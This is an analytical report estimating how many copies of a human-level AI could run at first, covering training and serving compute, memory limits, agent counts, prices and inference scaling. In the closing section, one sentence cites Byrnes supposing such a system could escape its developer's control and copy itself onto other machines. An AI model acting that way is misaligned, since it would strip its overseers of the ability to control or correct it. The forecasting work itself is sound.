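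If Carlsmith is right, some learning process can reach human level with about 10^24 operations. GPT-4 took twenty times as many to train and fell well short of human level, so computing alone is not enough. The 10^24 figure also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over many millions of lifetimes. A programmer would have to supply whatever evolution built in. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the necessary structure by trial and error, but nobody has done it.

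In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes compares how much computing brains and AI systems need for training relative to use. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computing as one year of the engineer's work. In Karnofsky's forecast, training an AI system takes several hundred million times as much computing as running it for a year. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference except that the algorithms are different.

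By his own estimate of the brain's computing power, 20 years of learning take about 6 × 10^22 operations. A hundred high-end gaming PCs from 2023, running at full speed, could do that in about three months. In that case, people could train a human-level system from scratch on ordinary hardware that no government could trace.

Byrnes also questions whether the first human-level system will come from a giant cluster. People run many more experiments on small clusters than on large ones. A start-up or university group might find an algorithm that improves much faster with scale, and bring it to human level on the chips it already has. That could take less time than rewriting the algorithm to run on a giant cluster and persuading investors to pay for one.

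One reply from proponents of scaling is that people stop learning too early. Carl Shulman has argued that a brain of human size would ideally learn for millions of years, but that early humans died long before they could benefit. His figure is consistent with the Chinchilla rule if each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as one parameter. Under that rule, a model of that size should train on 2 × 10^15 tokens, which would take about 8 million years at Epoch AI's figure of eight tokens of thought a second. On this view, human learning takes little computing because it stops far short of the ideal amount for a brain that size, and a developer that wanted the best model for its money would train for much longer.

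Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference. People often stop improving at a skill long before old age, which would be surprising if the brain could benefit from another million years of practice. He also expects the brain's learning algorithm to differ too much from a transformer for the Chinchilla rule to apply. Even if Shulman is right about the ideal amount of training, a skilled adult has reached human level without it, so the argument does not show that human level requires a huge training run.

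A stronger reason to expect a large training run is that researchers may reach human level before they discover a brain-like algorithm. Byrnes lists this first among the ways he might be wrong. Developers could lack an important principle of intelligence and make up for it with much more computing. His standard is also higher than this report's, since he means a system that can do science like the mathematician John von Neumann. He accepts that a very large language model might meet a lower standard without any new idea. By late 2026 language models were close to some versions of that lower standard, while no brain-like algorithm was anywhere near it.

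The large developers would also have a good chance of being first to find an algorithm that needs little computing. Most of their research computing already goes to experiments, so they can try more small ideas than a university can. If a smaller group published its method, the large developers could copy it. Epoch AI makes this point about copying in general, and adds that large labs still follow the academic literature and hire from universities.

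If a human-level system took little computing to train and a small group kept the algorithm to itself, the initial population would be much smaller. A cluster that performs 10^24 operations in four months does about 10^17 a second, enough to run only about 100 human-equivalent copies at 10^15 operations a second each. The group would start with those copies and could add more only as fast as it could rent chips. An established lab with a million H100-equivalents could start with up to a million copies of the same system.

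## What does it take to run today's models, and how many agents could existing chips support?

A lab with a million H100-equivalents might not be able to run a million copies of a model, even if one H100 can do the arithmetic for each copy. Each copy also needs memory for the text it is working on, and in long sessions the memory often runs out first. The most detailed estimate of how many agents the world could run therefore starts from the supply of memory instead of FLOP/s.

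### How chips serve a model

Chips serve a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, they process the prompt, and can work on all its tokens at once. For each token, they store numbers called keys and values in the KV cache. The model uses these numbers when it compares later tokens with that one. Without the cache, the chips would have to process the whole text again for each new token they generate.

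In the second stage, called decoding, the chips write the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, they fetch the model's weights and the session's entire KV cache from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted next to the processor, and then do fairly little arithmetic. Operators therefore serve many sessions in a batch, so that the chips can fetch the weights once and use them to write the next token of every session. The chips still have to fetch a separate cache for each one, because each session has its own text.

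In a May 2026 article on the compute crunch, Epoch AI worked through these steps for Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which it can read at 576 terabytes a second, and can perform 7.2 × 10^17 low-precision operations a second. At half a byte per weight, the model occupies 500 gigabytes, less than 4% of the memory.

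If the rack runs only one session, fetching 32 billion weights takes about 28 microseconds and the arithmetic takes about half a microsecond, so the processors are idle 98% of the time. A hundred or more sessions together need nearly all of the trillion weights, which take about 870 microseconds to fetch, but one fetch serves all the sessions. With 870 sessions of about 8,500 tokens each, the rack spends about another 450 microseconds fetching caches, and then has 870 new tokens, one for each session.

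Reading the prompt, called prefill, uses the processors much more heavily than writing the answer. Reading an 8,000-token prompt takes about a millisecond of the whole rack's arithmetic, twice as much as writing a 1,000-token answer. Operators can schedule this work for when the processors would otherwise be waiting for memory. In the example, both the memory and the processors are fully busy at about 870 sessions, when the rack writes around 670,000 tokens a second. Beyond that point, extra sessions only slow the others down. With 25,000-token prompts, the processors are fully busy at just 130 sessions, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

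Memory therefore limits how fast a rack can write, while arithmetic limits how fast it can read new text.

### Why agents need so much memory

Most of what agents read is text they have read before. An agent fixing a bug may take a hundred steps, and at each one the model needs the record of all the earlier steps. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Most of the agents' tokens were reread text. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark of coding sessions with up to a million tokens of context, in which more than 95% of the input is already in the KV cache. It also states that long agent sessions now make up most of the traffic that AI companies serve.

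As long as the cache stays in memory, the chips can skip almost all of the prefill. Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 kilobytes of cache per token, so a long session takes several gigabytes. The table shows how many sessions one GB200 rack can hold and how many it can run at 35 tokens a second each. Epoch AI considers that roughly the slowest speed users will accept.

| Stored context (tokens) | Memory per session | Sessions that fit | Sessions at 35 tokens a second |
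|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.28 GB | 46,000 | 13,000 |
| 25,000 | 0.88 GB | 15,000 | 4,100 |
| 128,000 | 4.5 GB | 2,900 | 800 |
| 256,000 | 9 GB | 1,400 | 400 |

The last column adjusts for how chips perform in practice. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design, and found that the chips read memory at about 30% of the advertised speed and lost about 5 milliseconds at each step. Those tests used much smaller systems than a full rack, so the figures are approximate. At 35 tokens a second, a step can last 29 milliseconds, long enough to read about 4.1 terabytes. The weights account for half a terabyte, leaving 3.6 terabytes for the caches.

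With 128,000 tokens of context in each session, the rack can run about 800 sessions at once, or 11 per chip, and generates 28,000 tokens a second in total. Its memory could hold more than three times as many sessions, but the rack could not read their caches fast enough.

Operators can partly overcome this limit with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. This yields about three tokens for each pass through the memory. If the processors can keep up, the rack could then run all 2,900 sessions at 35 tokens a second, and the size of its memory would become the limit.

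Model designers also accept extra arithmetic to save memory. Kimi K2.6 stores its keys and values in a compressed form, which makes the cache much smaller but requires three or four times as much arithmetic for attention during decoding.

Epoch AI's total of 500 million tokens a second for 128,000-token prompts comes to only about 10,000 per rack. But Epoch assumed that every request was an entirely new prompt followed by a 1,000-token answer, which it acknowledged was a simplification. For agents that reuse their caches, the estimate is probably three to ten times too low.

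### Tests on real hardware

The benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) directly measures how many agents a system can serve. It replays recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in public software projects. The sessions have up to 200 turns, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens. The testers keep doubling the number of agents until the system becomes too slow, then search for the largest number it can sustain. At the easiest of three service levels, 75% of requests must run at at least 20 tokens a second, and 95% must begin receiving an answer within ten seconds.

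Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives the June results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model. Each GB300 chip could serve 57.5 agents, 41 times as many as the 1.4 that each H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, could serve. But the GB300 performs only about 15 times as many operations a second as the H200, even at its lowest precision.

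Memory explains much of the difference. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, which would take up 800 gigabytes at half a byte each. H200s usually come in servers of eight with about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, so the weights leave only about 41 gigabytes per chip for caches. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes, which leaves 276 gigabytes per chip. The GB300 also has faster memory and faster links to the other chips in its rack. The comparison probably overstates the GB300's advantage somewhat, because Nvidia tuned the software for the GB300 test, whereas Artificial Analysis did its own setup for the H200 test.

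By the table's method, a chip running Kimi K2.6 with 25,000 tokens of context could serve about 57 agents, almost exactly the number in the GB300 test. The close match is partly luck, since DeepSeek V4 Pro is a larger model and the benchmark allows slower service and speculative decoding. Still, it suggests the calculation is roughly right.

Better software can raise these numbers quickly. In June the GB300 served 61,400 agents per megawatt of chip power. Forkast reports 91,507 at 20 tokens a second. If both figures are for the same service level, the same chips can now run about 50% more agents. Neither figure includes the electricity for cooling and networking.

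Nvidia promises a much larger improvement from Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that a Vera Rubin rack can do up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as a GB300 rack. This is the manufacturer's best case, so the typical gain will probably be smaller.

With differences this large, FLOP/s is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can run. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their arithmetic. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) combined this index with data on chip sales to estimate the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity mentioned in the first section. In May, Epoch AI had expected the world's serving capacity to grow only 3.4-fold a year. Counting only H100-equivalents would have underestimated the year's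 growth in agent capacity by a factor of about 1.8.

### Prices and costs

Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost $30 in May, and Kimi K2.6 cost $4.

These prices exclude input, which users pay for separately at a lower rate, with a further discount for cached text. Agents read so much that input can be most of the bill. Epoch AI calculated that $300 would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, if the model read 25 tokens for each one it wrote and 80% of the input came from the cache. With input included, Kimi's output therefore costs about $12 per million tokens, three times the list price.

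A price also includes the seller's profit, and developers rarely disclose what serving a model costs them. DeepSeek did so for one day in February 2025. Its service read 608 billion tokens, more than half of them from the cache, and wrote 168 billion, using about 1,800 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost about $87,000 for the day, or 52 cents per million tokens written, including the cost of reading. DeepSeek calculated that charging every user the price of its R1 model would have brought in $562,000, more than six times the cost of the chips. It actually earned much less, because it sold some tokens at lower prices and gave many away in its app. The cost figure leaves out research and staff.

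Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half the price of its GPT models as gross profit, while Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, charges little more than its costs. If so, producing a million output tokens would cost about $15 with GPT-5.5 and nearly $4 with Kimi K2.6.

The guess about Kimi fits badly with the article's estimate of how fast chips can serve it. With 25,000-token prompts, 3.4 million chips would generate 6 billion output tokens a second, or about 6.4 million tokens per chip-hour. At $12 per million tokens, each chip would bring in $76 an hour. Even if a GB200 rented for $37.50 an hour, ten times the H100 price assumed in the previous section, that revenue would be twice the rental cost. Either Kimi's price includes a large profit, or real services generate far fewer tokens per chip than estimated, for example because demand drops at night. DeepSeek's figures show that large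 margins are possible.

The cost of running a model also depends on the chip. SemiAnalysis estimates that at July 2026 prices, large cloud companies paid 48% more to serve DeepSeek V4 Pro on AMD's MI355X than on Nvidia's B200. Nvidia's newer B300 cost 10% more than the B200 for the same work.

### Counting the world's agents

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI reached its October count of 33 to 171 million frontier agents. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can produce, so the researchers began with projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027. They calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips this memory could supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run, counting each continuously running session as one agent.

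If the chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of frontier models, the count would rise to about 1.9 billion agents. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. The frontier agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and the DeepSeek agents as many as 8 billion. Li and Bye compare these figures with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

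The benchmark results above suggest that a GB300 can run 57 to 86 agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If so, 1.9 billion agents would need 22 to 33 million chips. Each chip would run only about one to eight frontier agents.

Developers don't publish the size of their frontier models, so outsiders cannot calculate how much memory an agent needs, as they can for Kimi or DeepSeek. Epoch AI lists the cost of an agent-hour among the inputs to its estimate, along with memory supply and serving benchmarks. If that cost comes from list prices, it includes the developers' profit, and the chips could run more frontier agents than the estimate suggests.

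Li and Bye's revenue estimates imply a price of about $18 to $45 per agent-hour. They estimate that a fifth of the computing would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if it served paying customers at current prices. A fifth of 33 million agents would work about 58 billion hours a year, and a fifth of 171 million about 300 billion. The price range assumes that the lower revenue goes with the smaller number of agents and the higher revenue with the larger. For comparison, Anthropic spent about $22 per agent-hour in an experiment where agents running Claude Opus 4.6 did alignment research.

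The compute-crunch article estimates how many tokens could be produced on chips that companies had bought by the end of 2025. Its estimate of 20 billion tokens a second for 8,000-token prompts would support about 570 million sessions, each writing 35 tokens a second. With new 128,000-token prompts, the chips would support only 14 million sessions. The estimate for short sessions with Kimi K2.6 is therefore several times as many copies as the October estimate for frontier agents, on perhaps a tenth to a seventh as many chips. The difference comes from the choice of model and the length of the sessions.

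The Blackwell chips in that estimate, the GB200s and GB300s, made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power and a similar share of its memory speed. By Epoch AI's count, all the AI chips shipped by the five largest designers can together read 68 to 75 million terabytes a second from memory, and the Blackwell racks account for about 28 million of that. Counting every chip could therefore multiply the totals by up to 2.5, but probably by less, since older chips can perform poorly on large models, as the H200's result shows.

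### Agents are not workers

If each agent in the October count wrote 35 tokens a second (126,000 an hour) and needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's software tasks, it would do between 0.13 and 1.3 hours of human work per hour. The 33 to 171 million agents would then amount to between 4 million and 215 million human-equivalents on such tasks.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the number of "digital employees" at 6.8 million in March 2026, but estimates that they could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people, or 10 to 100 people per agent. The same agents would be no faster than people at clicking through ordinary desktop software, and may be slower, because they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, so each agent might replace less than one person in that kind of work.

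The chips are also used for other work, from training models to generating video. If only a fifth of the computing were available for agents, as in Li and Bye's revenue calculation, the October estimate would fall to between 7 and 34 million agents. Some of the chips may also arrive long before a data centre is ready for them.

Existing customers may soon want more tokens than the chips can supply. In May, Epoch AI put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, based on how much the heaviest users consume. Meta's employees averaged about a million output tokens a day, and Apple reportedly let some of its engineers spend $300 a day on AI. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI every day all used it this heavily, they alone would need that much. Google's token use and the estimated world total have both grown about tenfold a year, far faster than serving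 capacity. Anthropic has already reduced its customers' quotas at busy times.

On the other hand, faster chips could make the October estimate too low. The method converts memory into GB300-equivalents, but a newer chip may run more agents per gigabyte. If Vera Rubin chips could run even three times as many per gigabyte as GB300s, the estimate for those chips would be only a third of the true number.

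The first human-level system may also need more memory than today's frontier models. It might have more weights, or each agent might have to keep track of a months-long project. If each agent needed ten times as much memory, the shipments through 2027 would support between 3 and 17 million agents.

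## Could the first human-level systems be too expensive to run in large numbers?

Developers can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each task, which is called inference scaling. If the first human-level system depends heavily on inference scaling, each copy will need far more computing power than most forecasts assume. Fewer copies could then run at once, and an hour of their work might cost more than an hour of a person's.

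### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord made this case in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a February 2025 essay for the research group Forethought. He revised it that October as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report for GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. Ord starts from reports that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, possibly because developers were running out of good training text. OpenAI's o1, by contrast, did better on difficult mathematics the longer it reasoned about each problem. Ord supposes that developers put most of their additional computing into longer reasoning for users and little into bigger models.

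If each task takes a hundred times as much computing, the same chips can handle 1% as many tasks at once. The 3 million copies of GPT-5 that Davidson's assumptions implied would become 30,000. Ord adds that one could equally think of this as the same number of copies working a hundred times more slowly. Amodei's copies would then work at a tenth of human speed to full human speed, instead of 10 to 100 times human speed.

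Ord thinks a human-level system that owed its ability to pretraining might well cost much less than a person, so its developer could sell its work at a large profit and buy more chips with the money. But each tenfold increase in inference could also make a system up to ten times as expensive to run. For a time, human-level systems might then exist but cost more than the people they could replace. Governments could see demonstrations, and safety researchers could study the systems, before the systems had much effect on the economy.

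A hundredfold increase in token use would be enough to make such systems too expensive to run in large numbers today. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human software work, which would cost $4 to $40 at Claude Fable 5.2's output price, excluding input costs. A hundred times as many tokens would cost $400 to $4,000, more than almost any employee earns in an hour.

Ord's supposition about pretraining fits the years up to 2025 better than it fits 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster.

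### Trading training against inference

The Forethought essay offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two ways of using computing. It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

**effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference**

Ten times the inference is therefore worth about 5 times the pretraining (10^0.7), and a hundred times the inference is worth about 25 times. Andy Jones's 2021 work on board games and a 2023 Epoch AI report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson suggest that ten times the inference is often worth 3 to 10 times the pretraining, and the 0.7 comes from the middle of that range. In Ord's own example, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with 10^27, which is close to the 6 × 10^26 that the rule gives.

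By the same rule, Ord's figure of 1% needs adjusting. He compares the long-reasoning model with an equally capable model that gets its ability from extra pretraining instead. That model would need 25 times the pretraining compute and, under the Chinchilla rule, five times as many parameters, so each copy would take five times as much compute to run. On identical chips, the long-reasoning model could therefore do 5% as much work as the larger one.

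However, if both training runs took the same time, the larger model's developer would also have a training cluster 25 times as fast. Starting from 3 million copies, the pretraining route leads to 15 million copies on the new cluster, 500 times as many as the 30,000 that the inference route leads to on the old one.

Inference scaling helps most with tasks whose answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time. The gains often level off after computing has increased by a few orders of magnitude. Users can decide how much computing to use on each task, so the average depends on how often they need a large amount. If one task in ten needs a thousand times the usual computing, a whole job needs about a hundred times as much, but if only one task in a thousand does, the job needs about twice as much.

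Long reasoning can also cost more per token, because long sessions run into the memory limits described in the previous section. A developer can avoid some of this extra cost by running many short attempts in parallel.

### Greenblatt's 20,000 experts

In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated how many such systems could run at first. He supposed that AI systems would first match top human experts about three years after he wrote, at ten times the experts' cost. When he wrote, OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on computing. If that tripled every year, it would reach about $15 million an hour by then. At $300 an hour for a human expert, the AI version would cost $3,000 an hour, so OpenAI could run 5,000 at once. Greenblatt multiplied by four because AI systems can work around the clock, and got the equivalent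 of 20,000 experts.

His spending forecast of roughly $130 billion a year looks sound so far. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, and that this spending is growing fourfold annually. At that rate, it would pass $130 billion during 2027. At Anthropic's current spending, the same calculation gives about 6,000 experts.

This result depends entirely on the tenfold cost, which is only an assumption. If the systems instead cost 3% as much as people, as one analysis found for current models, $15 million an hour would pay for the work of 6.7 million experts.

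Davidson's 2023 takeoff report also allowed that the first system might be expensive and that the AI workforce might start out smaller than the human one.

In a more extreme case, a developer might reach human level only by combining every technique it has with its largest model, very long reasoning and thousands of agents checking one another, and running it all on a large part of its fleet. There might then be only one such system at first. If it needed 100,000 H100s, it would cost $375,000 an hour at the 2023 rental price used earlier. A company might pay that for a demonstration, or for a problem nobody else could solve, but would be unlikely to pay it for office work.

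### Have the best results become more expensive?

OpenAI's o3 was early evidence for Ord's view because it showed that a developer could greatly improve performance by spending more on inference. In December 2024 it scored between 76% and 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, compared with 25–32% for o1. The higher-scoring version cost about $3,000 per puzzle, and o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

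A year later, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* looked for the same pattern in METR's software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord took a chart of time horizon against cost and divided cost by time horizon to get an hourly cost. Human engineers cost about $120 an hour. At their most economical, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs.

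Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on o1 and might be several times too high. A 2026 LessWrong post, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, finds a more serious problem, which is that Ord's costs are the maximum that METR allowed for any single task. To reach a horizon of one or two hours, a model must also succeed at some much longer tasks, so the maximum has to be high enough to cover them. By Ord's method, GPT-5 needs more than $10 per task to reach that range, but its successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. The post estimates that Ord's method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

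Using METR's data on individual attempts, the post finds that frontier models complete tasks near their time horizon for roughly 3% of the cost of a person, and that this share has not risen as the models improved. Limiting the models to 1/4 or even 1/32 of human cost barely slows progress, and the time horizon doubles about every three months with or without these limits.

Those costs cover only successful attempts, which are probably cheaper than average. Including failures raises the costs noticeably for o1 and o3 but makes little difference for most other models. The tasks are also the kind of clearly specified software work that suits AI best. Even so, this is better evidence than Ord's chart, because it uses the actual cost of running the models on each task. According to the post, the first human-level systems may still cost more than people, though cheap ones should follow soon after.

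Greenblatt explains in *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks* why the two sides can disagree about the same rising bills. A model's bill may rise because it is doing bigger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them, or because it uses more computing for the same amount of human work. Only the second lowers the number of human-equivalents. Greenblatt suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came with bigger jobs at a similar fraction of human cost, with exceptions such as the models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

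This could change for longer tasks. METR (2026) noted in July that the returns to extra spending vary between domains. In some, each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points to a score, while in others it multiplies performance by the same factor (a power law). Greenblatt gives the example of a domain where a model needs eight times the computing to do tasks twice as long, so the model's cost per hour of human work replaced quadruples with each doubling of task length. A model that did one-day tasks at 3% of human cost would then do four-day tasks at about half of human cost and eight-day tasks at nearly twice human cost.

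METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon" to measure how cost-effective agents are compared with people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports underwhelming early results on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, though newer models may do better.

### What a research result cost in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) gave the cost of two pieces of expert-level research. The first was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. A team of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in the underlying mathematics that nobody had exploited, which effectively halved the scheme's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The project took about 60 hours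 and $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices, with occasional guidance from one researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography.

That is nearly $1,700 an hour, more than five times what Greenblatt assumed for a top expert. But $100,000 would pay such an expert for only about eight weeks, so Claude was cheaper if a cryptographer would have needed longer than that to find the attack. Nobody knows how long a cryptographer would have taken, though two years of review suggest more than eight weeks. The price also leaves out Anthropic's less successful projects, including its work on three other well-known algorithms, which had so far produced only small improvements.

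If the whole $1,700 were spent renting H100s at $3.75 an hour, it would cover about 440 of them. A lab with a million H100-equivalents could run at least 2,000 such projects at once, and probably more, since the price includes Anthropic's profit. The HAWK project therefore fits much better with an initial population in the thousands, at least for the hardest work, than with a single expert-level system occupying much of a fleet.

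The second result was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard of its type. It also cost about $100,000 and took a billion output tokens. At Epoch AI's rate for human thought, a person would need about 16 working years to think that many tokens.

Two researchers then took nearly a month to check the attack and become confident in it, and Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning the necessary cryptography and preparing the paper. At $300 an hour, that time would cost roughly as much as the computing. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human checking, rather than computing, is the main cost of complex tasks.

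The post also examines how failures raise the cost of long tasks. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour, and completes an eight-hour task half the time, it will complete a 40-hour task one time in 32. On average it would need 32 attempts instead of two, each five times as long, so every hour of useful work would cost 16 times as much. In the post's revised model, the chance of success falls less steeply as tasks get longer, but the cost per success still rises faster than task length.

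### Moving the cost into training

A developer could also use long reasoning during training, so that users don't have to pay for it every time. The developer would let one model reason at length, then train another to give the same answers directly, which is called distillation. Each copy of the second model would be much cheaper to run than the first model reasoning at length.

Ord himself discusses this possibility, with the example of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program combined a neural network, which suggested promising moves, with a search that consulted the network thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind had the program play 25,000 games against itself, trained the network to predict the moves the search chose, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days, the network with search was rated 5,185, while the best human players are rated in the low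 3,000s. The network without search was rated 3,055, about professional level.

AlphaGo Zero reached professional level twice, with very different amounts of computation per move. After 36 hours of training, the version that used search had surpassed the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. By day 40, the network could play like a professional with less than a thousandth as many calls per move. If human-level AI followed the same path, only the compute-heavy version would be good enough for a few weeks. Then a much larger population of copies, each needing far less compute, would run on the bigger cluster that the extra training had probably required.

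Ord doubts that repeated distillation will work as well for language models. It could stall after a few rounds or require a larger model each time, and by October 2025 he had not seen any lab succeed with it. He is also sceptical about reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that a developer needs 10,000 times as much of it to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference. He concludes that most further gains from this kind of training will require longer reasoning.

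Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord read his estimate from a few points on an OpenAI chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that the methods have probably improved since. It agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but expects the resulting costs to fall quickly, partly because models can learn to reason more concisely. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by less than the token count, about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

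### How long would a high cost last?

The most careful study of falling prices, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), multiplied the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks. This captures the cost of long reasoning, which a comparison of token prices would miss. Among the models that offered the best value, the study estimated that the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year for graduate-level science questions, 11.7-fold for competition mathematics and 4.7-fold for software engineering. The software engineering estimate is based on only 13 data points, so the true figure could be anything from a slight rise to a 32-fold fall.

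In September 2026, Epoch AI reported an even faster decline, 13-fold per year, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. According to Epoch, the prices of electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell that quickly.

Only part of this decline lets the same chips run more copies. Some comes from cheaper hardware, and some from competition, which reduces sellers' profits but not the computing needed. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, where profits are small, and divided out the improvement in hardware. The remaining decline was about threefold a year.

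The table shows how many years it would take to eliminate a cost penalty at each rate. The fastest is the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the highest scores on the science questions.

| Annual fall in cost | 10-fold penalty | 100-fold penalty | 1,000-fold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (algorithms alone) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 13-fold | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
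| 31-fold (highest scores) | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The number of copies would grow faster than costs fell, because developers are also spending more. If a developer tripled its spending each year while costs fell fivefold, it could run 15 times as many copies every year, going from 30,000 to 3 million in about 1.7 years. But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the decline in costs, since distilled models do better on them than in real use. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as general agents, however well they are trained.

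Greenblatt expects a much shorter delay. He thinks experts could be scarce and expensive for three months or less, because they would themselves work on making AI cheaper. Costs would have to fall 10,000-fold a year to eliminate even a tenfold penalty in three months, which is far faster than any rate in the table. At the 50-fold annual improvement he used as an illustration, it would take about seven months.

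These rates all describe how fast an existing capability becomes cheaper. The cost of running the best available model on the three benchmarks in Gundlach and colleagues' study rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as each earlier level of performance became cheaper. The first human-level system will by definition be at the frontier, so it may be expensive when it arrives, however fast its cost falls afterwards.

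A developer would not have to use an expensive human-level system for everything. In a reply to Greenblatt, a commenter imagines expert-level systems that cost ten times as much as a human, alongside weaker but still competent ones that cost a hundredth as much as a human. Under Greenblatt's other assumptions, a developer with $15 million an hour to spend could put a tenth of it into the expert-level systems and the rest into the weaker ones. It would then have the equivalent of 2,000 top experts and 18 million less capable workers.

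## Would they run on one company's computers or on most of the world's?

The first copies of a human-level system would run on chips its developer already had. Commenters on the November 2024 course post that forecast populations for 2030 argue about how many more chips the developer could get, and how soon.

The post counted only a cluster the size of the one that trained the system. It argued that a company would find few extra chips to rent because rivals would be competing for them, and that a government's security rules would probably keep the system off outside machines. It allowed for a doubling if the developer stopped training, and for another doubling or tripling if two or three developers succeeded.

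Steven Byrnes replied that the competition argument doesn't work. Suppose company A has AI that can replace a skilled person in any remote job, and company C rents out computers. A can turn C's computers directly into revenue, so it can pay more for them than any customer without such AI. It can then spend the profits on renting more computers, until it has nearly all of them. If company B has such AI too, A and B bid against each other. That affects which of them gets C's computers and at what price, but the same number of copies of human-level AI run on them either way.

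Byrnes also listed ways the system could spread without its developer renting anything. Someone could leak or steal the weights, other companies could build a similar system, or the system could escape its developer's control and copy itself. He expected it to stay on one developer's chips for a few months at most. For most planning purposes, he would count all the world's computers, including home PCs.

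### How much the dispute changes the count

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate for OpenAI implies that each H100-equivalent could do the work of about 15 people working eight-hour days, on tasks that GPT-5 could do. The table applies that ratio to larger and larger sets of chips.

| Chips at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| One large training cluster | 100,000 | 1.5 million |
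| Half of OpenAI's fleet | 870,000 | 13 million |
| OpenAI's whole fleet | 1.74 million | 25 million |
| Five frontier labs together | 6.1 million | 89 million |
| All AI chips in operation | 12–16 million | 175–233 million |
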